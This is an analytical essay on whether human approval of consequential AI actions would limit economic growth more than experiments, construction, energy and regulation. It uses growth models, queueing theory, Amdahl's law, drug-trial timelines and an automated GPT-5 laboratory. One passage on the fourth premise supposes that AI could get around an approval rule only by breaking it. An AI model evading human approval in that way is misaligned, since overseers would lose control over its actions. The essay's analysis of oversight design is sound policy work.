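# Do experiments, construction, energy and regulation limit AI-driven growth before human approval does?

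## The proposal and the argument for its low cost

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would keep AI systems as tools. A system could analyse, plan and recommend, but a person would have to approve each consequential action before it went ahead.

The obvious objection to requiring human approval is that it could make an economy much poorer than one without the requirement. An AI system might produce in an hour a factory design that an engineer needs a week to review. One reply is that the economy would have to wait anyway, because experiments, factory construction, new power supply and permits all take time. If those set the pace, human approval might add almost no delay.

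### Tool AI

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation, gives a concrete version of the proposal in its AI Pathways project, which describes two possible futures. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, after interviews with people such as the economist Anton Korinek and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. In the Tool AI Pathway, developers build powerful systems with limited agency, which assist people and do not act autonomously. These systems are meant to provide many of the benefits that people usually expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental work a human can. The scenarios run to 2035, and the institute offers them for criticism, without predicting or endorsing either.

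"Limited agency" leaves open who decides what. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, comes closer to a rule in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He sets two requirements for meaningful human control. First, people must stay centrally involved in what the system does and not delegate key decisions to it. Second, where a system does act alone, its builders must guarantee limits on what it can do, which means giving a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. Requiring human approval of every consequential decision is the strictest form of the first requirement. The number of decisions people would have to approve depends on what counts as consequential. A rule that covers new factories and drug trials would require far fewer approvals than one that covers every software release.

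Aguirre thinks that by forgoing AGI "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI systems they have, that narrow systems already beat humans at particular tasks, and that scientists with strong tools can do much of what autonomous AI scientists would do. He grants that cures for diseases would take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". If the argument from physical limits works, forgoing AGI would delay cures less than this concession suggests. When a new drug spends years in trials and days awaiting human approval, most of the wait would remain without the approval step.

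A commenter on the launch post pointed out that a ban on AI agents had won one vote out of 39 in a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum. A member of the Foresight Institute project replied that people had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that keeps open the option of building AGI later. A temporary restriction is much easier to defend on grounds of cost than a permanent one.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures against which British officials can test their policies. In one of them, "Augmented Growth", AI systems can automate most of what a remote worker does, but social, legal and practical considerations keep people in the loop for most tasks. They review outputs, deal with stakeholders and set strategy. Growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s, and the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s. Computing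 power is short because adoption has outpaced the electricity grid and the data centres, so the scenario includes a physical limit as well as a human one.

In the companion scenario, "Transformation Economy", AI has the same capability score but people are pushed out of the loop. Productivity rises dramatically, yet Britain gains almost nothing, because unemployment and lower wages depress demand and the profits go abroad. Together, the two scenarios make it seem that keeping people involved costs the economy nothing, or even benefits it. But this result depends on who gets the money and has nothing to do with experiments or power lines. Both scenarios are also stories built on assumptions, and the Government Office for Science attaches no likelihoods to them. It warns that whatever keeps people in the loop in 2030 may not do so later.

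### Growth rates and the comparison case

Growth of a third over ten years is fast by recent British standards but very slow compared with the rates that writers about full automation discuss. An economy that grows at a rate $g$ each year doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years, and small differences in $g$ compound into enormous differences in output.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, but it argues for a far larger effect. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define explosive growth as a year in which world output rises 30 percent above its previous peak. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes even faster growth, with a fully automated economy doubling roughly every year.

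| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | Output per person in rich countries, recent trend |
| 2.9% | 24 years | 1.3 times | "Augmented Growth" in the 2030s, upper end |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | China's sustained catch-up growth |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | Threshold for explosive growth |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times | Binder's estimate for full automation |

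The cost of human approval is the difference between output without it and output with it, so the estimate depends heavily on the baseline chosen for output without approval. Today's economy is a poor baseline because any AI boom would exceed it, making the approval rule look costless however much larger the boom would have been without the rule. A half-automated economy is also a poor baseline because a shortage of human workers holds its output down, so the cost of approval would look low for a reason unrelated to approval.

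The right comparison for the rule is full automation, in which AI and robots do all productive work and no action waits for a person's permission. Any remaining limits on that economy's growth come from something other than a lack of people. The rule would also reduce growth most in this comparison, so finding only a small reduction would be a strong result. The comparison is useful even if full automation is far off or impossible.

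Why would automating labour change the growth rate so much? In the account that Erdil and Besiroglu give, labour is the one major input that an economy cannot expand by reinvesting its output. Machines can make more machines, but they can't make more people. Their simplest model has output $Y = A L^{0.7} K^{0.3}$, where $K$ is capital, $A$ is a fixed level of technology and $L$ counts workers, human or digital. Some investment buys capital and some buys digital workers, at $\bar c$ dollars each. With a savings rate $s$, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

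$$\bar c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000.$$

At the hardware prices the two economists used, and on a middling estimate of how much computation a human brain does, a digital worker costs about \$15,000. The condition then holds once the economy saves a fifth of its income, which is ordinary for a Western country. If the estimate for the brain is ten times higher, the worker costs \$150,000 and the economy would have to save all its income. The model also leaves out the price of robots. However, predicted growth fell only slightly when the economists let new investment take effect gradually over a few years.

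### Nine objections to explosive growth

After arguing for explosive growth, Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine factors is to block it. They rate four "very unlikely": research turning out harder than expected, people preferring goods made by humans, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and ultimate physical limits such as the speed of light. They rate five "unlikely": regulation, inputs that nobody can expand quickly, slow automation of the harder tasks, AI systems that don't reliably do what people want, and statistics that miss the growth. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AGI.

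The doubts that remain after the review are mostly about how strictly governments will regulate and whether land, energy and capital will limit production. The review estimates that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold with no gain in efficiency, which would take between 17 and 18 years at 30 percent a year. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and buildings and cities cover roughly 1.5 million of 100 million habitable square kilometres. Capital is a harder case because the concern is how fast it can grow. China has sustained growth of around 10 percent a year for long periods and reached about 15 percent at its fastest, so the 30 percent threshold is double the best on record. The review doesn't consider that far-fetched if AI helps with the building.

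Physical limits could still be important under full automation. The test was whether a limit would keep growth below 30 percent a year, and an economy can grow that fast even if most of the time goes to waiting for factories to be built.

Human approval itself turns up twice in the review. Under regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu mention laws that would bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. Under unreliable AI, they consider people keeping the key decisions for themselves out of distrust, and allow that human decision-making could then become the bottleneck. They treat it as a share $f$ of tasks that AI cannot take over. If AI makes everything else practically free, and the economy's resources move into the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

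$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another; below one, each input is essential and scarcity of any one holds back the rest. With a tenth of tasks left to people and $\sigma$ at one half, output rises a hundredfold. With a quarter left and $\sigma$ at one third it rises eightfold, and at those values, they concede, the need for human decisions could plausibly block explosive growth. (An eightfold rise averages 30 percent a year only if it arrives within about eight years.)

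The formula leaves out factories and permits, and it lets AI output on the automated tasks grow to infinity. An economy that can't get there, because the power plants aren't built, loses less than the formula implies by keeping people in charge of a tenth of its tasks. The review treats physical bottlenecks and human decisions as separate obstacles to reaching the same growth threshold. The argument for the proposal's low cost is about which of the two would limit growth first.

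### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Physical and regulatory limits on output remain under full automation.
2. Those limits hold activity below the level that human approvers could handle.
3. While they do, loosening approval adds little output.
4. This stays true for as long as the approval policy lasts.

In economists' terms, the physical limit is then a binding constraint, because loosening it would raise output, and approval has slack, because people could approve more than they are asked to.

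Someone who denies the first premise thinks that sufficiently capable AI would remove the limits, because simulation would replace experiments, robots would build in days, and governments would grant permission quickly. Human approval would then be the main remaining delay, and it could slow growth from a machine pace almost to a human one. Few people would claim that AI could remove the limits on physical construction. Regulation is a harder case, because clearance from a public authority is usually a human decision too. Counting it among the limits that make the added delay from human approval small risks using one form of approval to justify another.

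The second premise can fail even if the first is true. Limits might be real and still allow more activity than people can examine. An economy that doubles every year is physically limited, in the sense that it doesn't double every month, but it might still require more consequential decisions than the available competent people can make. Whether it does depends on the number of decisions per factory or per experiment, which the growth models above don't include.

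Denying the third premise means claiming that approval reduces output even when the approvers have time to spare. A finished building can stand idle over a weekend while a decision sits in someone's inbox, and an approver can refuse something that would have worked. Jones and Tonetti, economists who study automation, model an economy of "weak links", where every task is essential and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Improving a strong link in this economy adds little output, which supports the argument. It adds none only in the extreme case where no task can substitute for another at all, which is why the premise is worded as "little" output rather than "none".

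The fourth premise is about time, and someone could accept the other three for 2030 and reject it for 2040. The economy would keep doubling without a matching increase in the number of people available to approve things. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the more powerful AI turns out to be, the more easily it will get around bottlenecks of every kind, so serious bottlenecks tend to disappear together. An approval rule would be the exception, because AI could get around it only by breaking it. But the policy may not last long enough for this problem to arise. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers evaded the bans for decades, and the government had repealed them by the 1840s. In Forethought's interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder likewise expects competition to make low-growth restraint unstable.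 If the policy collapses early, or if its supporters always meant it to be temporary, the fourth premise has to hold for less time than it would under a permanent policy.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of checking the result rises, which makes people's capacity to check a key constraint. They expect firms to respond by deploying AI without checking its work. On their account, a rule against this would reduce output because there would be too few people to do the checking.

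## What it means for human approval not to bind

Someone who claims that human approval doesn't bind could mean that there are enough people to check and approve AI's work, that nothing waits for them, or that more of their attention would improve very little. A shortage of approvers could reduce output, but so could delay, even when the approvers have time to spare. Approval can also contribute to production much as skilled labour does, if more careful review leads to better factories.

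### Approval as a capacity

Let $P$ be the yearly output that physical limits allow, and let $H$ be the output for which people can examine all the necessary decisions. Actual output is the smaller of the two:

$$Y = \min(P, H).$$

An economy might have the materials and machines to build 400 factories a year. Each factory needs 50 approvals, and the available people can properly examine 30,000 proposals a year, enough for 600 factories. The economy therefore builds 400. Its approvers could examine another 10,000 proposals, and hiring more of them would not increase the number of factories built.

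The shadow price of a constraint is the extra output gained by loosening it by one unit. In this economy the shadow price of physical capacity is one, because the means to build a 401st factory would yield a 401st factory. The shadow price of approval capacity, written $\lambda_H$, is zero. Mathematicians call the general rule complementary slackness. When an economy makes the most of what it has,

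$$\lambda_H \,(H - Y) = 0.$$

At least one of the two factors, the approvers' spare time and the gain from more approval capacity, must be zero. If approvers have time to spare, more approval capacity adds nothing.

The marginal output cost of approval, meaning the output lost by requiring a little more of it, is therefore exactly zero while $H$ exceeds $P$. The government could raise the requirement from 50 approvals per factory to 75 without reducing output. Requiring a 76th approval would reduce output by about five factories a year, and requiring 100 would reduce it by a quarter.

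*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, would reduce the number of human approvals by letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. It also describes how to estimate how many decisions people can properly examine. An organisation sets a maximum load for each reviewer and adds known errors to the requests. It then compares how many of these errors reviewers catch at their normal pace with how many they catch when they have enough time. If they miss many more at the normal pace, the true $H$ is lower than the number of approvals suggests.

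The calculation also treats approvers as interchangeable. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, point out that the scarce people are often a narrow group, such as senior reviewers or specialists who handle difficult cases. If every factory needs a decision from one of a few fire-safety engineers, their capacity sets $H$, and spare time among other staff doesn't raise it.

### Approval as a delay

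Whether a wait for approval delays a project depends on the project's critical path, the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest. An extra day anywhere on that path delays completion by a day. A delay to any other step does not delay completion unless it is long enough to make another sequence the longest.

Suppose a plant takes 104 weeks to build without approvals, and an approval rule adds four sign-offs of two weeks each. If work stops for every sign-off, the plant takes 112 weeks, about 8 percent longer. If three of the sign-offs happen while equipment is being fabricated, only the fourth adds to the schedule, and the plant takes 106 weeks, about 2 percent longer. The approvers do the same amount of work in both cases.

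Project managers call the spare time on the shorter chain "float". If fabrication takes 20 weeks and the three sign-offs happen one after another during that time, taking six weeks in total, there are 14 weeks of float. Slower approval can use up that float. At eight weeks each, the three sign-offs would take 24 weeks, four weeks longer than fabrication.

| Arrangement | Two weeks per sign-off | Eight weeks per sign-off |
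|---|---|---|
| All four on the critical path | 112 weeks (+8%) | 136 weeks (+31%) |
| Three alongside a 20-week fabrication | 106 weeks (+2%) | 116 weeks (+12%) |

Hiring more approvers shortens these delays only if proposals are waiting for an approver to become free. It doesn't shorten the wait for a committee that meets once a fortnight.

Whether approval can overlap with other work depends largely on when the relevant information arrives. A person can review the layout of a control room while a supplier makes the turbine, but nobody can decide how to respond to a test result before the test has finished. Approvers can sometimes decide early, but with less information. Overlap also depends on how the approval rule is designed. In the software that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes, a request for review pauses the action in question until a person decides. Other work can continue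 if it doesn't depend on the answer.

A longer project doesn't always mean fewer projects. If a construction crew stands idle during all four sign-offs, it finishes a plant every 112 weeks instead of every 104 and builds 7 percent fewer. If it can work on another site while it waits, it may build as many plants as before, with each opening eight weeks late. (Late opening still has a cost in an economy that reinvests its output, because each factory helps to build the next ones.)

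### Amdahl's law

The same eight weeks become more expensive as everything around them speeds up. A formula from computing describes how. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, wrote about the limits of computers with many processors, and engineers named the formula after him. If a fraction $p$ of a job runs $N$ times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

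$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N},$$

which can never exceed $1/(1-p)$, however large $N$ becomes.

In the plant with all four sign-offs on its critical path, approval takes 8 of the 112 weeks, so $p$ is about 0.93. If AI and robots did everything else ten times faster, the project would take 18.4 weeks, a speedup of six. The other work would take only 10.4 of those weeks, so the sign-offs would add 77 percent to the schedule, up from 8 percent. If everything else were instant, the project would take 8 weeks, a speedup of 14.

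The argument from physical limits therefore depends on the physical steps staying slow. Suppose that 60 of the original 104 weeks go to steps that no AI can shorten, and that AI eliminates the other 44. The four sign-offs then add eight weeks to the remaining 60, or 13 percent, which is more than before but far below 77 percent.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the same formula to human judgement. In Liang's model, an AI agent can't reliably infer what a person wants for some fraction of a task's decisions, and this fraction replaces $1-p$. If it is a tenth, AI can speed up the task at most tenfold. Liang also simulated tasks of up to 5,000 decisions. Making the agents more accurate and better at correcting themselves reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but effort still grew in proportion to task size. Liang acknowledges that the model comes close to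 assuming this proportionality, so the simulation can't show that real work behaves this way.

Liang treats physical waits, such as clinical trials, as a separate bottleneck and adds them to the wait for human approval. This is correct when one wait follows the other, but when they run at the same time, the total delay is the longer of the two. The defence of human approval relies on the waits running at the same time.

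Amdahl's law also doesn't determine how many projects can run at once. A thousand plants could each wait eight weeks for approval and still open in the same year, if there were enough approvers.

### Why queues form before capacity runs out

So far we have assumed that each approval takes a fixed time. In practice the time depends on how busy the approvers are, and it starts to rise well before they reach full capacity, because proposals arrive at uneven intervals. An approver may have nothing to do on Monday and then receive twelve proposals on Tuesday, too late to use Monday's idle hours to review them.

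The simplest model of a queue has one approver who takes proposals in order of arrival. They arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ an hour, and the approver can decide $\mu$ an hour on average, with the time for each decision varying at random (following an exponential distribution). The approver is busy for a share $\rho = \lambda/\mu$ of the time, called utilisation. The mean time from a proposal's arrival to the decision is

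$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{1/\mu}{1-\rho}.$$

If a decision takes an hour on average, a proposal takes two hours from submission to decision when the approver is busy 50 percent of the time, 10 hours at 90 percent and 100 hours at 99 percent. At 99 percent the approver still has spare capacity, so approval isn't binding in that sense, but a proposal takes two and a half working weeks to be decided.

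Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general formula for the wait before a person begins on a case. With one reviewer it is

$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{1+c^2}{2}\cdot m,$$

where $m$ is the average human time that a case takes and $c$ measures how much that time varies (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If every decision took exactly an hour, $c$ would be zero and the wait would be half as long as in the simple model. A few very long cases have the opposite effect, because everything behind them has to wait.

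AI assistance can therefore reduce the average time per case and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a reviewer receives seven cases every ten hours. Without AI, a case takes an hour on average, with the same random variation as before, and the average wait for the reviewer to start is 2.3 hours. With an AI draft, the reviewer needs only 18 minutes to check a case, but one draft in twenty contains a mistake that the check misses and that later takes ten hours to repair. The average human time per case falls to 48 minutes, but the average wait rises to 4.3 hours.

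Bartolucci and Vivo also conclude from their model that a long queue makes it rational for reviewers to let more AI output through unchecked and to examine the rest less carefully, because time spent on one case delays all the others. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers, though *Agent-Native Applications* likewise warns that frequent or hurried requests can make reviews worse. A short queue is therefore weak evidence of spare approval capacity, since the approvers may have kept it short by no longer reading the proposals.

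Proposals wait much less when many approvers share one queue. At 90 percent utilisation, the average wait before someone starts on a proposal is nine hours with one approver, about 40 minutes with ten interchangeable approvers, and just over a minute with a hundred. A national pool of generalists could therefore work near full capacity without much delay. But if every chemical plant needs the same specialist's signature, that specialist would have to be idle much of the time to give quick answers.

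### Approval as an essential input

The formula $Y = \min(P, H)$ allows no substitution between physical capacity and approval, but some is often possible. Reviewers with more time can catch more bad designs, so the same steel yields more working factories. If reviewers are scarce but steel is plentiful, a builder can reuse a design that people have already reviewed, even if it takes more steel than a new one would.

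If the elasticity of substitution $\sigma$ is one half and the two inputs have equal weights, output is their harmonic mean:

$$Y = \frac{2PH}{P+H}.$$

A 1 percent rise in approval capacity $H$ then raises output by about $P/(P+H)$ percent, where $P$ is physical capacity. That is 0.09 percent when approval capacity is ten times physical capacity, 0.5 percent when the two are equal, and 0.91 percent when approval capacity is a tenth of physical capacity. Raising both inputs by 1 percent would raise output by 1 percent, so approval accounts for 9, 50 and 91 percent of the combined gain in these three cases. For other elasticities of substitution $\sigma$ below one, approval's share is $1/\left(1+(H/P)^{(1-\sigma)/\sigma}\right)$.

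| Approval capacity | No substitution | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times physical capacity | 0% | 0.5% | 9% | 27% |
| Equal to physical capacity | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A tenth of physical capacity | 100% | 99.5% | 91% | 73% |

If building capacity and human approval can substitute for each other at all, the marginal cost of approval stays above zero, and its size depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for capital and labour, which they regard as an upper bound on the elasticity between tasks. None of these numbers measures substitution between building capacity and human approval. Where the law requires approval, that elasticity is probably close to zero, because extra building capacity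 cannot replace a missing permission. It is higher to the extent that more review improves what gets built.

Jones and Tonetti also give computing as an example of an input that became abundant. Computing power has grown enormously since the late 1990s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3 percent to 3.0 percent. In a competitive market, an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when the input grows by 1 percent. Computing therefore became less important at the margin as it became plentiful. The model predicts this when the elasticity of substitution is below one. Approval would follow the same pattern if $H$ grew faster than $P$. However, approvers' salaries would not measure approval's importance, because they pay for approvers' time and not for what a permission is worth.

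An input can also remain important when few tasks still require it. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one example, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated each year, until people do almost nothing. Labour still earns about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to people are essential and machines have made everything else cheap. By the same logic, an approval rule that covered only a small share of economic activity could still bind.

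Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that in research, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of such weak links are removed. Defenders of human approval can accept this, because power plants and laboratories may be the scarcer weak links.

### Marginal cost and total cost

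Shadow prices measure the effect of slightly more or slightly less approval. A government deciding whether to have an approval rule at all needs to know the rule's total cost compared with full automation, and the shadow price can be a poor guide to that total.

If approvers can handle 399 factories and physical capacity allows 400, the marginal loss from limited approval is as high as it can be, because approving one more factory would allow one more to be built. The total loss is only that one factory.

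The more worrying case for the proposal is a low marginal cost with a high total cost. If removing the rule has the same effect as unlimited approval capacity, the total cost is the sum of all the small gains along the way:

$$Y(\infty) - Y(H) = \int_H^{\infty} \frac{\partial Y}{\partial h}\, dh.$$

If approval capacity is ten times physical capacity and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is 9 percent below what unlimited approval would allow. The shortfall is only 0.2 percent at an elasticity of 0.3, but 52 percent at 0.7. In that last case, a 1 percent rise in approval capacity would add just 0.27 percent to output. The 52 percent figure is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that more review keeps improving the same factories long after real reviewers would have run out of faults to find. Still, it shows that small marginal gains can add up to a large total.

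A more practical difficulty is that $P$ itself may depend on the rule. In the example with 400 factories and approvers for 600, adding approvers would not increase output. But without the rule, AI systems might have tried new construction methods without asking anyone, and the economy might by now be able to build 500 factories a year. The rule would then reduce output by a fifth, and counting idle approvers would not reveal the loss. Refusing projects that would have worked, or discouraging people from proposing them, also lowers physical capacity, while refusing projects that would have failed raises it. To conclude from spare approval capacity that the rule as a whole has little effect on output, one also has to show that physical capacity would be much the same without it.

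### Questions to ask of a physical limit

The form of the argument depends on whether the physical limit is a capacity, which restricts how much the economy can do in a year, or a waiting time, which restricts how soon a particular thing can finish. A shortage of large transformers limits capacity, so it matters how many decisions each project needs and whether approvers can handle as many projects as there are transformers. Concrete that needs four weeks to harden imposes a waiting time, which adding cement mixers won't shorten.

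Whether approval delays a project also depends on whether people can decide while another limit is holding it up. A firm waiting for a transformer can get its other approvals in the meantime, and they add nothing to the schedule if they arrive before the transformer does. An engineer can review the wiring plans while the concrete hardens. But if a decision depends on a strength test of the hardened concrete, it cannot begin until the four weeks are over, and the time it takes is added to the wait.

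## How long experiments take, and how much of that time is spent deciding

Most experiments involve waiting. A laboratory can buy more incubators and grow more cultures at once, but it can't make any one culture grow faster. If discoveries depend on a long series of such waits, even full automation wouldn't remove them, and a person who approves each new experiment may add very little to the total time.

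### Amodei's argument

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei explains why even very capable AI would not transform science overnight. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, was trying to predict the speed of progress and did not have an approval rule in mind. He imagines millions of AI systems, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. Their effect would depend on how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. Those returns are low when something else limits progress, as when an air force with no planes left hires more pilots, or a laboratory with a cleverer plan must still wait for mice to grow old.

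Amodei expects extra intelligence to help little where the outside world is slow, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and each experiment often builds on the last. He expects the same where data are scarce. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, so a superintelligent physicist might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Some systems are also so complex or chaotic that more intelligence barely improves predictions. His other limits are the laws of physics and human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials. A rule requiring human approval would be another human constraint.

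Even so, Amodei forecasts very fast progress. He argues that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, and for most of that time no experiment was holding them up. Amodei guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one because, even with many projects running side by side, experiments and equipment need an "irreducible" number of attempts, each with its own delay.

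The forecast makes it harder to use the argument to defend human approval. By Amdahl's law, the more AI speeds up the rest of a research project, the larger the share of its time the same approvals take up. The effect is weaker if much of the extra progress comes from running more projects at once, because each project is then shortened less.

### Where the years go in drug development

Drug development is the usual example of slow experiments, and researchers have measured its stages, which begin with work on cells and animals. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* gives a median of 5.1 years between first financing and first human trial for nine American start-ups that developed their own biological drugs. This interval only roughly measures the time spent on cell and animal work, because some companies began trials before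 they raised any money.

Human trials usually have three phases. Phase I mostly tests safety, Phase II is used to find the right dose and early signs of benefit, and Phase III tests the benefit in a large group. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives durations for these phases and the regulator's review for 2011 to 2020, which add up to about 10.5 years. The table combines these figures with Amodei's rough durations for single experiments.

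| Stage | Time | What fills the time |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment on cells | Days to weeks | Biological waiting |
| One animal study | Months or more | Biological waiting |
| All work before human trials | About 5 years | Biological waiting and preparation |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | Preparation, recruitment and biological waiting |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | Mostly recruitment and biological waiting |
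| Phase III | 3.3 years | Mostly recruitment and biological waiting |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | Human decision |

The phases include preparation and data processing as well as biology. Ken Getz, who directs a centre for the study of drug development at Tufts University, gave the time each part takes in a talk included in CTTI's *The State of Clinical Trials* (2025), the slides from a meeting on improving trials. Phase II and III trials outside cancer took an average of 146 days from the final trial plan to the first patient's first visit, another 852 days to the last patient's last visit, and 60 more to finish the database. Cancer trials took about as long to prepare, but 1,327 days from the first visit to the last.

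Much of the long middle part is spent finding patients. Enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which uses figures from IQVIA, a company that runs and analyses trials. At about 500 days, this suggests that recruitment takes up more than half of the 852 days, though the two sets of figures cover different trials. AI can't increase the number of patients, but it might find them sooner, and a sponsor with more money can recruit at more hospitals.

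Programmes also spend time between trials. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts these gaps at 17 months of a 9.3-year programme, or about 15 percent, down from 32 months in 2022, when the pandemic had caused widespread disruption. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by three months in 2025. Applied Clinical Trials attributes them partly to late decisions about which drugs to continue and partly to teams that aren't ready. The regulator's review, itself a form of human approval, takes about another 12 percent of a programme. Deciding could therefore account for as much as a quarter of the total, although some of the time between trials surely goes to preparation that isn't waiting on a decision.

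Some trials need years of preparation. *Path to Prevention Platform Trial in Early-Stage Neuronal Alpha-Synuclein Disease* describes a trial that will test several treatments in people with early signs of a brain disease. Its planners began work in 2022. American regulators received the first application in 2024, an ethics board approved the trial in August 2026, and the planners expected to screen the first participant late that year. They spent most of the time developing the concept and statistical models, getting everyone involved to agree, and choosing drug companies as partners.

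These parts can take much less time when people hurry. *Accelerated therapeutic development during COVID-19* found that treatments for the disease became available between 92 and 1,154 days after the declaration of a global health emergency. Getting to the first registered study took 7 to 383 days, emergency review took 15 to 271 days, and the studies themselves took up to 909 days.

Full automation would probably remove much of the preparation too. AI systems could write the trial plan, choose the hospitals and clean the data. Only the experiment time left after that is relevant to the argument about approval, and it may be much less than the 10.5 years that drugs take now.

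### An automated laboratory

Automation has already shortened the experimental cycle most visibly in laboratory work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to make proteins more cheaply with cell-free synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The mixture has dozens of possible ingredients that interact, so it is hard to improve by intuition.

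GPT-5 designed each batch of experiments for plates with 384 small wells. One plate tested 78 mixtures, four times each, alongside controls. Robots dispensed the liquids, left the plate at 30°C, usually for 20 hours, and measured the fluorescent test protein by how brightly the wells glowed. GPT-5 then interpreted the results and designed the next batch. Six rounds covered 480 plates and nearly 30,000 different mixtures in six months. The best mixture made the protein for \$422 a gram, against \$698 for the previous best method, and produced 27 percent more protein per litre.

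People still made many of the decisions:

- They set the goal and wrote the protocols that the robots followed.
- They bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 asked for, where a supplier sold them.
- They changed solutions that were hard to dispense, and improved the bacterial extract and the DNA between rounds.
- They prepared and loaded the materials.

The team did not need to check every plate, because software rejected any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out or that broke rules on volumes, controls and layout. So many designs failed that the team asked GPT-5 for twice as many as it needed. Only two of the 480 plates had basic flaws. In one of them, a unit conversion error left every well with nothing but glucose and ribose. A human reviewer might have noticed the error, but it ruined only one plate.

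The campaign is weaker evidence about AI's own contribution. The largest improvement followed the third round, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, more data and a paper on the previous best method, and supplied better extract and DNA. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that improving the protocols and handling the ingredients required human oversight, and that the result covers one protein in one system.

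The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each. The 20-hour incubation, the minimum time set by the biology, was only about 4 percent of a round. The remaining 19 days presumably went on preparing materials, running dozens of plates through the machines and making changes between rounds.

A person could easily have approved every plate at this pace. At 15 minutes a plate, 480 plates would take 120 hours, or three working weeks spread over half a year. If rounds of 80 plates followed one another every 20 hours, the laboratory would need to hire four or five people to keep a reviewer at work day and night. One laboratory could still afford that, but the time between rounds would be a bigger problem.

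### Approval's share of a cycle

Suppose an experiment takes time $c$, a person then takes time $d$ to approve the next one, and the laboratory does nothing in the meantime. Approval's share of the cycle is

$$\frac{d}{c+d}.$$

Waiting for approval reduces the number of experiments that can be run one after another in a year by the share of each experiment's total time spent waiting. A one-day approval therefore makes little difference to a slow experiment, but it takes up most of the total time when the experiment itself lasts less than a day.

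| Experiment time | Share taken by a one-day approval | Longest approval that takes under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.6% | 3 days |
| 20 days (a recent round at Ginkgo) | 4.8% | 25 hours |
| 20 hours (incubation only) | 55% | 63 minutes |
| 1 hour | 96% | 3 minutes |

A laboratory can reduce the share of time spent deciding without making anyone decide faster. A person might approve three rounds in advance, within stated limits, so that one day's delay covers 60 days of work. Ginkgo's software works similarly. People decide what kinds of mixture are acceptable, and the program applies those rules to each plate. Whether this would satisfy an approval rule depends on whether the rule counts every plate as consequential or only new kinds of experiment. A reviewer can also decide during the incubation what to do after each likely result, though this works badly when the result is unexpected.

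One day may be too optimistic for a serious review. *Scientific review of protocols to enhance informativeness of global health clinical trials* describes a service in which panels of three to eight experts reviewed 52 study plans. They finished 37 percent of the reviews in under 30 working days, 44 percent in 30 to 60, and the rest in more than 60 (twelve weeks).

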